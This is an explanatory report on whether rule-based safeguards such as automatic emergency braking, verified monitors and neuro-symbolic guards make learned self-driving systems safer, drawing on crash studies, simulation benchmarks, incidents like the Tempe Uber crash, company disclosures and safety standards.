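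To connect this model with the real software, Ishii recorded Autoware's commands on 163 simulated driving tasks in Tokyo's Shinjuku district and used a monitor to check them against the model's conditions. Each task ran in both a simple simulator and a more detailed one. The table shows the results for segments of these drives, with tolerances of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

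| Result | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Met every condition and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met every condition but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition along the way | 6.8% | 11.5% |
| Did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The zeros are encouraging because the proof shows only that some sequence of commands reaches the target, not that Autoware will issue it. But in roughly a sixth of the segments in one simulator and more than a fifth in the other, the conditions did not hold, so the proof did not apply. Another 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one produced no logs because planning or control failed.

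Ishii ran the monitor on recordings after the drives and left live monitoring and collision avoidance to future work. The result therefore concerns how well Autoware follows a path, not whether the path is safe. Path-following error still matters to a safeguard, because if a checker approves a path that passes 0.5 metres from a pedestrian and the controller can be 0.4 metres off, the real gap may be only 0.1 metres.

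Engineers can sometimes check the program itself instead of a model of it. Ishii cites work in which Nenchev and colleagues verified safety properties directly in the code of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead.

### The distances that the safeguard receives

All of these proofs start from measured distances and speeds, so a measurement error can cause a crash even when the braking code works as specified. Suppose AEB should brake 46.6 metres from the stationary car, but its distance readings are 10% too high. When the reading reaches 46.6 metres, the true distance is only 42.3 metres, and on a dry road the car hits the stationary one at about 30 km/h.

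If a perception contract limited the error to 10%, engineers could set the threshold at a reading of 51.2 metres, at the expense of more false activations. But no margin helps when the system fails to detect the other car at all.

In many modern cars, a neural network helps detect obstacles for AEB, especially when the system relies on cameras. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu, Sha and colleagues, 2022) observes that open-source driving software depends heavily on such networks. *Verifiable Safety*, a page from the University of Illinois research group CPSIL, points out that neural object detectors both determine whether an object is there and identify what it is. A safeguard against collisions mainly needs to know whether an object is there. Radar or lidar can often detect this with simpler software, though that software then has to distinguish a car from a harmless metal plate in the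 road.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post, argues for restricting a learned driver with simple, provable code. The guarantee holds only if the sensor data is correct, and the post proposes to establish that with the usual methods for hardware, such as known failure rates and redundancy. These methods work for a radar unit that breaks down at random, but less well for a vision network that misses the same kind of pedestrian every time, because the network's failure rate depends on where and when people drive.

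Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems detecting each object. They aim for no more than one death in a billion hours of driving, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. If each subsystem failed dangerously in about one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, but heavy rain or a low sun can affect several sensors at once.

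Hasuo describes proposals to make the rules tolerate measurement errors, to use a network's own confidence scores, and to look for contradictions between different kinds of sensor. These can let the safeguard slow the car when its information is doubtful. But if the camera network misses the stationary car with high confidence and no other sensor contradicts it, the braking program has no distance to compare with 46.6 metres, so it leaves the brakes off, as its specification requires on an empty road.

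## How well do such safeguards work, and where do they fail?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has a long record in cars that people drive. The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Its results, published in January 2025, cover about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The analysts didn't know how far or how carefully each owner drove, so they used as a baseline crashes that AEB can't prevent, such as being hit from behind. Relative to that baseline, cars with AEB ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for the oldest models to 52% for the newest.

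PARTS found only a 9% reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, studied nearly 1,500 pedestrian crashes and found that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer of them. The reduction was about a third in daylight and on lit streets at night, but the IIHS found no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

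Some of these failures are systematic. In tests the IIHS published in January 2025, three cars drove at night towards a dummy crossing the road. A Honda CR-V did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing, although these help human drivers see a person. Repeating the test with the same clothing would have produced the same crash.

### Why these figures do not transfer to a learned driver

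AEB helps people largely because it works even when they aren't paying attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cause 100 rear-end crashes. In 80 of them the driver was distracted, and AEB would have prevented 46. In the other 20 the obstacle was hard to see, and AEB would have prevented 3. AEB would then prevent 49% of all the crashes, which is the reduction PARTS measured. A learned driver isn't distracted by phones, so it might cause only the 20 crashes with hard-to-see obstacles, and AEB would prevent 15% of those.

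The true figure could also be higher than 49%. The learned drivers in Fail2Drive hit a solid wall with a photograph of a road on it, and a simple radar-based brake might have stopped for it. The benefit depends on how often the network fails in scenes that the safeguard handles well, which studies of human drivers cannot measure. Part of the benefit in those studies comes from warnings, which would not help a car with nobody at the wheel.

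### The American standard and its deadline

In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit AEB to nearly all their American vehicles. The IIHS confirmed on 2 December 2026 that the last of them had done so, according to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*. To qualify, a system only had to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

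Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, demands much more. The National Law Review lists its main requirements:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
- It must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.
- It must brake automatically before an imminent collision, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians.

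NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The 62 mph requirement forces the system to decide early. A car at that speed covers 27.7 metres per second. If its brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow it at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop, so AEB has to trigger two seconds before impact. A driver who means to steer around the obstacle can wait about a second longer.

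That helps explain the industry's objection. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, sued in January 2025 and called the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its head, John Bozzella, says the rule would make cars brake unpredictably, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. In November 2024, NHTSA had rejected most of the changes the industry requested.

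On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking (AEB) requirements from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. CollisionWeek reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which AEB on 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light. Jacob (2026) writes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the systems did not consistently avoid contact in those conditions. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts a final rule, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the new date as settled.

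The test results agree with the IIHS findings on unlit roads and with Consumer Reports' 2024 statement *NHTSA Protects Consumer Safety, Leaves Strong Automatic Emergency Braking Rule Intact*, which says that many systems are unreliable at higher speeds and for pedestrians at night. Ordinary AEB in 2025 models fell short of the standard, but the results don't rule out a system that could meet it. A developer who puts a factory AEB system beneath a learned driver will probably get the least help from it on fast, dark roads.

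### Braking for nothing

NHTSA has also asked for evidence on unexpected braking, and may reconsider parts of the rule if it proves dangerous, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. Much of the public evidence on such false braking comes from lorries. In May 2023 NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle in the road. Some stopped completely in a travel lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. Lorry drivers have also told regulators that the shadow of an overpass and guardrails on a bend set off the brakes.

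Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* recounts how a false activation of automatic emergency braking on a snowy Michigan highway made Carrie Moore's truck jackknife and nearly crash into the median. The investigation was still open more than three years after it began. Land Line belongs to an association of truck drivers that opposes the proposed mandate for automatic emergency braking on trucks. Eighteen complaints establish that false activations happen, but their rate can't be calculated without a mileage figure.

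A car that brakes when nothing is in its way can cause a serious crash. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second, with a lorry 60 metres behind at the same speed, and it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car stops after 56 metres, so the lorry has 116 metres in which to stop. If the lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the lorry slows at 4.5 metres per second squared, it needs 145 metres, 29 more than it has.

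A human driver can usually cancel automatic emergency braking (AEB). If engineers prevent the learned driver from cancelling the safeguard's braking, a false activation continues until the safeguard releases the brakes. A safeguard for a driverless car therefore needs a lower rate of false activations than AEB in an ordinary car.

Such a rate is hard to demonstrate. The federal standard includes two tests for false activations. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. A car that passes both could still brake for shadows or guardrails. By the same calculation as for deaths, a developer would need about 300,000 miles without a false activation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 miles.

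### Safeguards on learned drivers

In 2019, Kuutti and colleagues tested their "safety cage" on a deliberately weak network with ten hidden units. The network followed another car in simulated motorway driving, and the car ahead braked hard about once an hour. Without the cage, the network crashed six times in ten hours because it sometimes accelerated when the car ahead made an emergency stop. With the cage, it had no crashes in another ten hours, and the cage intervened for a total of 14.4 seconds, or 0.04% of the time. A larger network needed no interventions and had no crashes.

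This result is close to ideal for a safeguard, but the conditions were easy. Both the network and the cage received exact distances and speeds, and nothing could cross the car's path. Ten hours without a crash is also compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 crashes an hour.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, attached a safeguard to three end-to-end systems that drive from images in the CARLA simulator. Argus uses cameras to build a top-down picture of the surroundings and predicts where everything will be over the next three seconds. If its recent checks repeatedly predict a collision, a rule-based driver takes over, which can brake or steer around stationary obstacles. The learned driver regains control once its plans have passed several checks in a row.

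The team also ran Argus with exact scene data from the simulator to measure how much its camera-based perception limited its performance. The table gives collisions per kilometre on the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive.

| System | Without Argus | With Argus, camera data | With Argus, exact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

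Argus roughly halved the collisions, and the cars completed more of their routes because it could get a stalled car moving again. But about four collisions per kilometre remained even with exact data, so poor perception cannot explain most of them. Argus predicts that pedestrians will keep walking at a constant speed, which is often wrong. Its formula for following traffic also sets the car's braking at 20 metres per second squared, more than twice what tyres can achieve on a dry road, so the car may brake too late. Wang and colleagues did not test how much either assumption contributed to the collisions.

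With camera data, Argus took over before about 94% of violations, but roughly 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. On ten routes with UniAD, taking over after a single alarm caught every violation, but 70% of the takeovers were unnecessary. A much stricter trigger, based on the last ten checks, missed half the violations.

A brake-only safeguard cannot recover lost progress, and the effect is visible in the results of *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026). The guard sits between an unchanged learned driver, TransFuser v6, and the car's controls. Five rules limit the accelerator, brake and steering, for example when a pedestrian is about to enter the car's path, and the guard applies the allowed command closest to the driver's. The paper tests the guard on Fail2Drive, which pairs familiar routes with changed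 ones.

| Result on Fail2Drive | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success on changed routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped most in unfamiliar scenes, where a safeguard matters most for a learned driver. It also slowed the car, and the share of routes that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, whose scenarios TransFuser v6 already handled well, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%.

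The team ran only the guarded version and took the figures for the unguarded one from a public leaderboard, which makes the comparison less reliable than it looks. The pedestrian result is also based on few collisions. If it comes from the 300 runs on changed routes, collisions fell from 19 to 9, and chance could account for part of that drop. The evidence for a drop in collisions with fixed objects is stronger.

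### Guidance inside the planner

Developers can also build safety rules into the learned driver. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) does this with DiffusionDrive, a network that generates several possible paths. It adds training penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. In use, the system slightly varies the preferred path, scores the variations against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest.

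On 12,146 recorded scenes, the number of plans with a score of zero fell from 653 to 340. A plan scores zero if it hits someone, leaves the road or departs badly from the intended direction. Nearly all the improvement came from staying on the road, where failures fell from 448 to 154. The score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100. Other road users don't react in this benchmark, so these figures are not crash rates.

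DriveSafer improves the learned driver, but it is not a separate safeguard that a developer could verify on its own. The same network proposes the paths and predicts where a pedestrian will be. If the prediction is wrong, the system may score a dangerous path as safe. To prove that the car avoids pedestrians, a developer would still have to verify the whole network. Such guidance can reduce the number of failures that reach a safeguard, so a car could sensibly have both.

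### When one fault defeats both

Suppose a learned driver fails to brake for a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and the safeguard misses one pedestrian in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen in

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

or one encounter in a million. Now suppose half of the learned driver's failures happen because low sun blinds the cameras, and the safeguard uses the same cameras. In those cases the safeguard always fails too. This is a common-cause failure, and it accounts for 50 double failures per million encounters by itself.

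In general, let p be the learned driver's failure rate, m the share of pedestrians the safeguard otherwise misses, and c the share of the driver's failures whose cause also defeats the safeguard. Then

probability that both fail = p × (c + (1 − c) × m)

The table shows double failures per million encounters when p is one in 10,000.

| Share with a common cause (c) | Safeguard misses 1 in 100 | Safeguard misses 1 in 1,000 |
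|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 50.05 |

When half the failures have a common cause, making the safeguard ten times more reliable barely reduces double failures. Reducing that share from 50% to 1% cuts them by a factor of 25. This is the case for giving the safeguard its own sensors, preferably of a different kind. Radar works in darkness and glare, so it can detect a car ahead when the cameras cannot. NHTSA is investigating Tesla crashes in poor visibility in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A radar-based brake might catch such failures.

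In simulation, a guard from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues stopped the car at a painted wall that the network had treated as open road. The part of the guard that stopped it reacts to any solid object that the radar detects in the car's path, whether or not the network recognises the object.

But even with separate sensors, the guard and the network can fail for the same reason. The guard checks the area in front of the car for pedestrians, but it checks for vehicles and other obstacles only near the path that the network plans, which avoids many false activations from parked cars. It also narrows this zone when the network appears to be steering around an obstacle. So if the network wrongly plans to pass a stopped lorry with too little room, the lorry may fall outside the zone that the guard checks. Argus depends on the same kind of camera images as the systems it protects. Ice on the road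 would lengthen the stopping distance whichever part of the software ordered the car to brake.

Engineers can't easily measure c either. If the learned driver fails once in 10,000 encounters, they would need about a million encounters to collect 100 failures, and would then have to find out whether the safeguard would have failed in each. Simulation makes this easier, but a simulator with unrealistic glare would give the wrong value for c.

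Some developers reply that a second sensor introduces new errors. Elon Musk argued in August 2025 that disagreement between cameras and radar or lidar makes a car less safe, because the software has to decide which to believe, and said that Tesla had switched off its radars for this reason. The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 100 and each report a nonexistent one every 1,000 miles, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses only one in 10,000 but brakes falsely twice every 1,000 miles. If it brakes only when both agree, false braking almost disappears, but it misses about two obstacles in 100, twice as many as with one sensor alone.

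A badly chosen rule can therefore make two sensors more dangerous than one, but the example doesn't show that cameras alone are safer. A car without radar has no sensor disagreement to resolve, but it still hits a stationary lorry that its cameras miss. Cameras can do well in good conditions. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*, the later 2026 Model Y, which relies on cameras, was the first car to pass the agency's new driver-assistance tests. Tests under set conditions don't measure how often glare blinds those cameras on the road.

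### The crash in Tempe

In 2018 a conflict between sensors contributed to a decision to switch a safeguard off. On the night of 18 March, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's system was a modular stack, and its log allowed the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to reconstruct the last seconds in detail:

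1. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.
2. Over the next four seconds it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. Its designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. A hand-written rule then held back braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden reactions to false alarms.
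4. When that second ended, another rule permitted hard braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It hit her at 39 mph.

If the system had braked at its own limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the danger, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted AEB, but Uber disabled it whenever its own computer was driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the Volvo's brake unit could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its AEB switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results should probably be treated with some caution, but the simulated impacts were far slower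 than the actual one at 39 mph.

The NTSB put the immediate blame on the vehicle operator, who had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber's poor safety management. After the crash Uber removed the one-second delay and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's AEB could stay on.

The rules that held back the brakes in the Tempe crash were ordinary code that an engineer could have read beforehand, though the crash is sometimes cited as a warning about artificial intelligence in general. Readable rules are safer only if someone examines what they do in a case like this one. The crash also supports using an independent safeguard, because the Volvo's AEB did not depend on Uber's classification of Herzberg. But AEB could have helped only if it had stayed connected to the brakes, and Uber's engineers had practical reasons for disconnecting it.

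### What braking cannot fix

AEB is designed mainly for obstacles in front of the car. Argus can steer as well as brake, but Wang and colleagues report that it helped their three systems much less with some kinds of manoeuvre than with others. Each cell gives the success rate without and with Argus, using camera data.

| Manoeuvre | TCP | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 20% → 45% | 20% → 65% | 25% → 63% |
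| Merging | 14% → 34% | 13% → 29% | 14% → 31% |
| Overtaking | 20% → 20% | 13% → 22% | 20% → 20% |

When another car approaches from the side, braking can cause a crash. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is crossing a lane 3.5 metres wide at 8 metres per second. Its front has reached the middle of the lane when another car appears in that lane, 1.5 seconds away. If the first car keeps going, it clears the lane in 0.8 seconds. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops after 4.6 metres, with its rear 1.7 metres still in the lane.

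Distance and time to collision describe such conflicts poorly. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, note that fixed indicators suit particular patterns of conflict and miss more complicated ones. They trained a neural network to predict collisions from the messages that pass between the modules of Apollo, a modular driving system. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of safe frames, it recognised up to 37.8 percentage points more of the frames before a crash than the best existing monitor they tested. But someone would have to verify this network too. At ten frames per second, 5% also means a false alarm every two seconds on average, which is too often for the monitor to operate the brakes directly.

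A different approach coordinates several cars. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a layer that monitors all the automated cars in a scene and, when their plans conflict, gives the endangered cars new, compatible paths. In simulation, the layer cut safety violations by an average of 87.8% across seven driving systems. It cannot redirect a human driver who pulls out in front of one of these cars.

Stopping may also leave the car somewhere dangerous. Two fatal crashes into stationary Teslas on American freeways in 2025 showed this danger, regardless of why the cars had stopped. When the guard tested by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues detected that the learned driver had steered into the oncoming lane, the only command it still permitted was to stop there. In the simulator this counted as a timeout, but on a real road an oncoming car might hit the stopped vehicle.

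A rule that moves the car out of the way can also do harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her and stopped. The software misjudged the collision and did not detect that she was under the car, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but the software should have located her first.

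Some traffic rules have little to do with the distance to an obstacle. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because a child may be about to cross. A car can pass the bus with plenty of room on every side, which wouldn't trigger AEB. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses, in some cases after slowing or stopping first. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 such incidents.

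Engineers could add a school-bus rule to the safeguard, which would then have to recognise the bus, its lights and its stop arm. The Argus results for stop signs and red lights suggest that much would depend on that recognition. Argus eliminated stop-signal violations for all three learned drivers when it had exact data from the simulator, but with camera data the same rule reduced VAD's violations only from 0.41 to 0.26 per kilometre.

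## Do companies and regulators insist on a rule-based layer?

Waymo and NVIDIA both describe separate systems that check or accompany their learned drivers, and Tesla's figures show automatic emergency braking (AEB) activating while its network drives. Their public descriptions don't make clear how much of this protection consists of fixed rules. Regulators seldom ask for fixed rules. They mostly specify how a car must behave and leave the design to its manufacturer.

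### What the companies disclose

Waymo trains its model end to end, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in a structured form that other software can check. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a separate validation layer in the car then verifies the model's paths. Waymo doesn't say whether that layer uses rules, another network or both.

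Waymo's validation layer may be less separate than it sounds, because the learned decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the decoder missed a pedestrian at the kerb, it could generate a path that hits her and also leave her out of the validation signals, a common-cause failure. Checking paths directly against lidar or radar measurements would reduce this risk, but Waymo's description doesn't mention such a check.

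Waymo rejects driving with a network alone. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo executive Srikanth Thirumalai said the company had tried purely end-to-end driving and found that it fell short of Waymo's safety standard for a fleet of its size. Waymo's low crash rate makes his account somewhat more credible. But the company competes with the developers it is criticising, and its record can't show how its network would have driven without the validation layer.

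NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs two stacks side by side. NVIDIA describes them as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" and an end-to-end stack that runs the Alpamayo model. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the full system includes a "policy and safety evaluator". In NVIDIA's announcement of its Halos safety system, Marco Pavone, the company's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, explains the extra parts by saying that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers can't verify them part by part.

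These descriptions don't cover which stack takes priority when the two disagree. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the end-to-end stack plans to pass it while the certified stack plans to stop. If the certified stack always takes priority, the car may wait behind the van indefinitely. If the stack with the higher confidence score takes priority, the safety argument depends on a learned score.

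Mobileye, which devised the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, has argued against fully end-to-end driving. In an undated article about a demonstration by Elon Musk, it accepts that such a system might run for a few hours between failures, but argues that safe driverless operation requires many times that and that each tenfold improvement is harder than the last. Mobileye's founder, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Shwartz, contrast "monolithic" systems like Tesla's with "compound" ones that combine several components. However, the argument about tenfold improvements applies to any design. Mobileye's estimate of one hour between failures for Tesla also came from a single drive with software that is now old.

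Wayve sells its network to carmakers such as Nissan. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues for one general network that adapts to each customer's cars, because building a separate one for every application would overload the company. He makes this argument on commercial grounds, and it doesn't cover what a carmaker should put beneath the network. New cars sold in the European Union must have automatic emergency braking (AEB), whoever supplies the driving network, but that requirement alone doesn't determine whether AEB or the network controls the brakes when their commands conflict.

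### How often Tesla's emergency braking steps in

Tesla makes the clearest public statement against fixed rules. In *Article 39*, a set of safety studies for European regulators, the company says its network chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which it calls incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Yet the same document reports how often automatic emergency braking (AEB) activated while the network was driving.

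The table compares AEB activations per million miles from January to October 2025 when Full Self-Driving (FSD) was engaged and when people drove Teslas with the same safety features. "Collector" roads carry traffic within a town, and "local" roads lead only to particular addresses.

| Road | North America, FSD | North America, manual | Europe, FSD | Europe, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 31 | 119 | 8 | 113 |
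| Arterial | 34 | 176 | 7 | 304 |
| Urban collector | 44 | 231 | 119 | 454 |
| Local | 56 | 344 | 683 | 654 |

In North America, automatic emergency braking (AEB) activated 67,434 times over about 1.9 billion miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, or about once every 28,000 miles. So a safeguard already operates beneath the best-known end-to-end system. Tesla defines AEB only as a feature that detects obstacles the car may hit and applies the brakes, so it's unclear from the definition whether AEB uses rules or another neural network.

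Tesla interprets the lower FSD figures as a sign of fewer near-misses. That may be right, but the figures could also be lower because a supervising driver often takes over before AEB has to act, and because drivers choose when to engage FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

The European figures come from Tesla's own test drivers, whom it trains to intervene as little as possible. On local roads, their cars triggered AEB 12 times as often as customers' cars did with FSD in North America, while the rate for manual driving was only about twice as high. You would expect this if customers supervising FSD prevent many of the situations that would otherwise trigger AEB. But the comparison rests on 37 activations over 54,000 miles and several software versions, and on highways the rate was lower in Europe than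 in North America.

### The case for trusting the network

Whoever writes a rule has to decide in advance what the car should do, whereas the network can use the whole scene as input. In a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy wrote that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier.

Tesla sought an exemption from the limit on sideways acceleration in the European rules. Tesla's studies use a threshold of 3 metres per second squared. At that acceleration, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needs about 16 metres to move 2 metres sideways. At twice the acceleration, it needs only 11. If a child runs out 13 metres ahead and the next lane is clear, a car that keeps to the limit will hit a child it could have steered around. Whoever wrote the limit was probably thinking of comfort and control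 on ordinary bends.

Rules can also make a good driving system worse. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues placed on TransFuser v6 helped on unfamiliar routes but lowered the car's success on Bench2Drive, which it already handled well. An override may also create distribution shift. If a safeguard brakes hard halfway through a lane change, it can return control to the network with the car slow and straddling two lanes, a situation that the network's training may barely have covered.

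Defenders of safeguards can reply that a rule only has to do better than the network in the few moments when it intervenes. Engineers can keep those moments rare by having the rule brake only when a collision is close, and they can allow hard steering in an emergency. When a rule turns out to be wrong, as Uber's one-second braking delay was, they can find the line of code and change it.

Neither argument settles whether a particular safeguard makes a particular car safer. Let c be the number of crashes per million miles that the learned driver would cause alone, counting only the kind that the safeguard is meant to prevent, and let e be the share it prevents. Let f be the number of false activations per million miles, and h the chance that one of them causes a crash. The safeguard reduces the number of crashes if

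c × e > f × h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguard prevents half of these crashes but brakes falsely 10 times per million miles, and that one in 1,000 of those false activations causes a crash. False braking would then cause one crash every 100 million miles, so the safeguard would reduce crashes overall if the learned driver alone would cause more than one of these crashes every 50 million miles.

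A good enough network would therefore be safer without this safeguard. But to show with 95% confidence that the network was that good, a developer would need to drive about 150 million miles with the safeguard switched off and without such a crash. Retraining the network would weaken that evidence. Improving the safeguard is probably easier. If it had one false activation per million miles instead of 10, it would be worth keeping until the network caused fewer than one crash every 500 million miles.

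Developers could collect better evidence without switching anything off. They could reconstruct each AEB activation in a simulator and rerun it without the braking to see whether the car would have crashed. They could also run a new rule without letting it control the car, and record when it would have intervened. Tesla's 67,434 activations would be a good place to start, because the published counts don't show how many of them prevented a crash. If one in 100 did, AEB prevented about 670 crashes in ten months. If only one in 10,000 did, it prevented about seven, and false activations could have caused more than that.

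### What the safety standards ask for

Engineers also have standards to follow, each covering a different reason the car might brake too late for the woman at the kerb.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. Developers derive safety requirements from each hazard, assign them to parts of the car, and trace every requirement to a test. An end-to-end network has no separate parts to assign requirements to, but developers can still apply the standard to everything around it. NVIDIA says its DriveOS operating system meets the standard's strictest level, ASIL D, but that rating doesn't measure how well a network running on it drives.

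The standard also lets developers divide a strict requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. This gives them a practical reason to add a simple safeguard, since they can verify its share of the requirement by ordinary methods.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any component failing. For example, the cameras and computer may work perfectly while the network fails to respond to a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and reduce the risk from those they haven't found. With a learned driver, this search has no obvious end. PlanT 2.0 failed in Fail2Drive when the cones were removed from a roadworks scene but the sign was left in place, a change few engineers would have thought to try.

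ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It extends safety work to issues such as data quality, robustness and uncertainty, so developers would have to check, for example, whether the training data included enough people in dark coats. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 requires safety analysis in every phase of development. It also finds that current standards lack specific provisions for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that newer driving systems build on.

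To conform to UL 4600, first published in 2020, the developer of an autonomous vehicle must provide a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the car brakes for pedestrians at night, each backed by test results or analysis. The standard doesn't prescribe a software design, so a developer can argue from road mileage, a verified safeguard or both. However, an argument that relies on the network alone is subject to all the difficulties of testing that network.

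### Adapting fault analysis to a network

Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to adapt two established methods to end-to-end systems. Failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail. Experts score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to get a risk number. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

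Both methods assume that parts either work or fail and that engineers can trace causes to effects. In a fault tree, an end-to-end network would normally be a single box labelled "network fails", which is correct but not very useful. To get more detail, the team analysed a reference design with an image encoder, a component that predicts future scenes, and a path planner. They then matched the usual categories of failure, such as "incorrect value", with failures typical of AI, such as reporting a pedestrian who isn't there.

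This analysis led them to add three parts. A policy monitor estimates whether the network is in an unfamiliar situation. A safety evaluator uses rules and physics to reject unsafe paths, and an arbitrator selects the highest-confidence path that passes both checks. The table shows four of the eight failures they scored, before and after such measures.

| Failure | Severity × occurrence × detection | With added measures |
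|---|---|---|
| Imaginary obstacles caused by storing the network's numbers less precisely | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 9 × 7 × 1 = 63 |
| Wrong prediction of how others will move | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 9 × 7 × 1 = 63 |
| New kinds of road user missing from the training data | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | 9 × 6 × 1 = 54 |
| Physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 |

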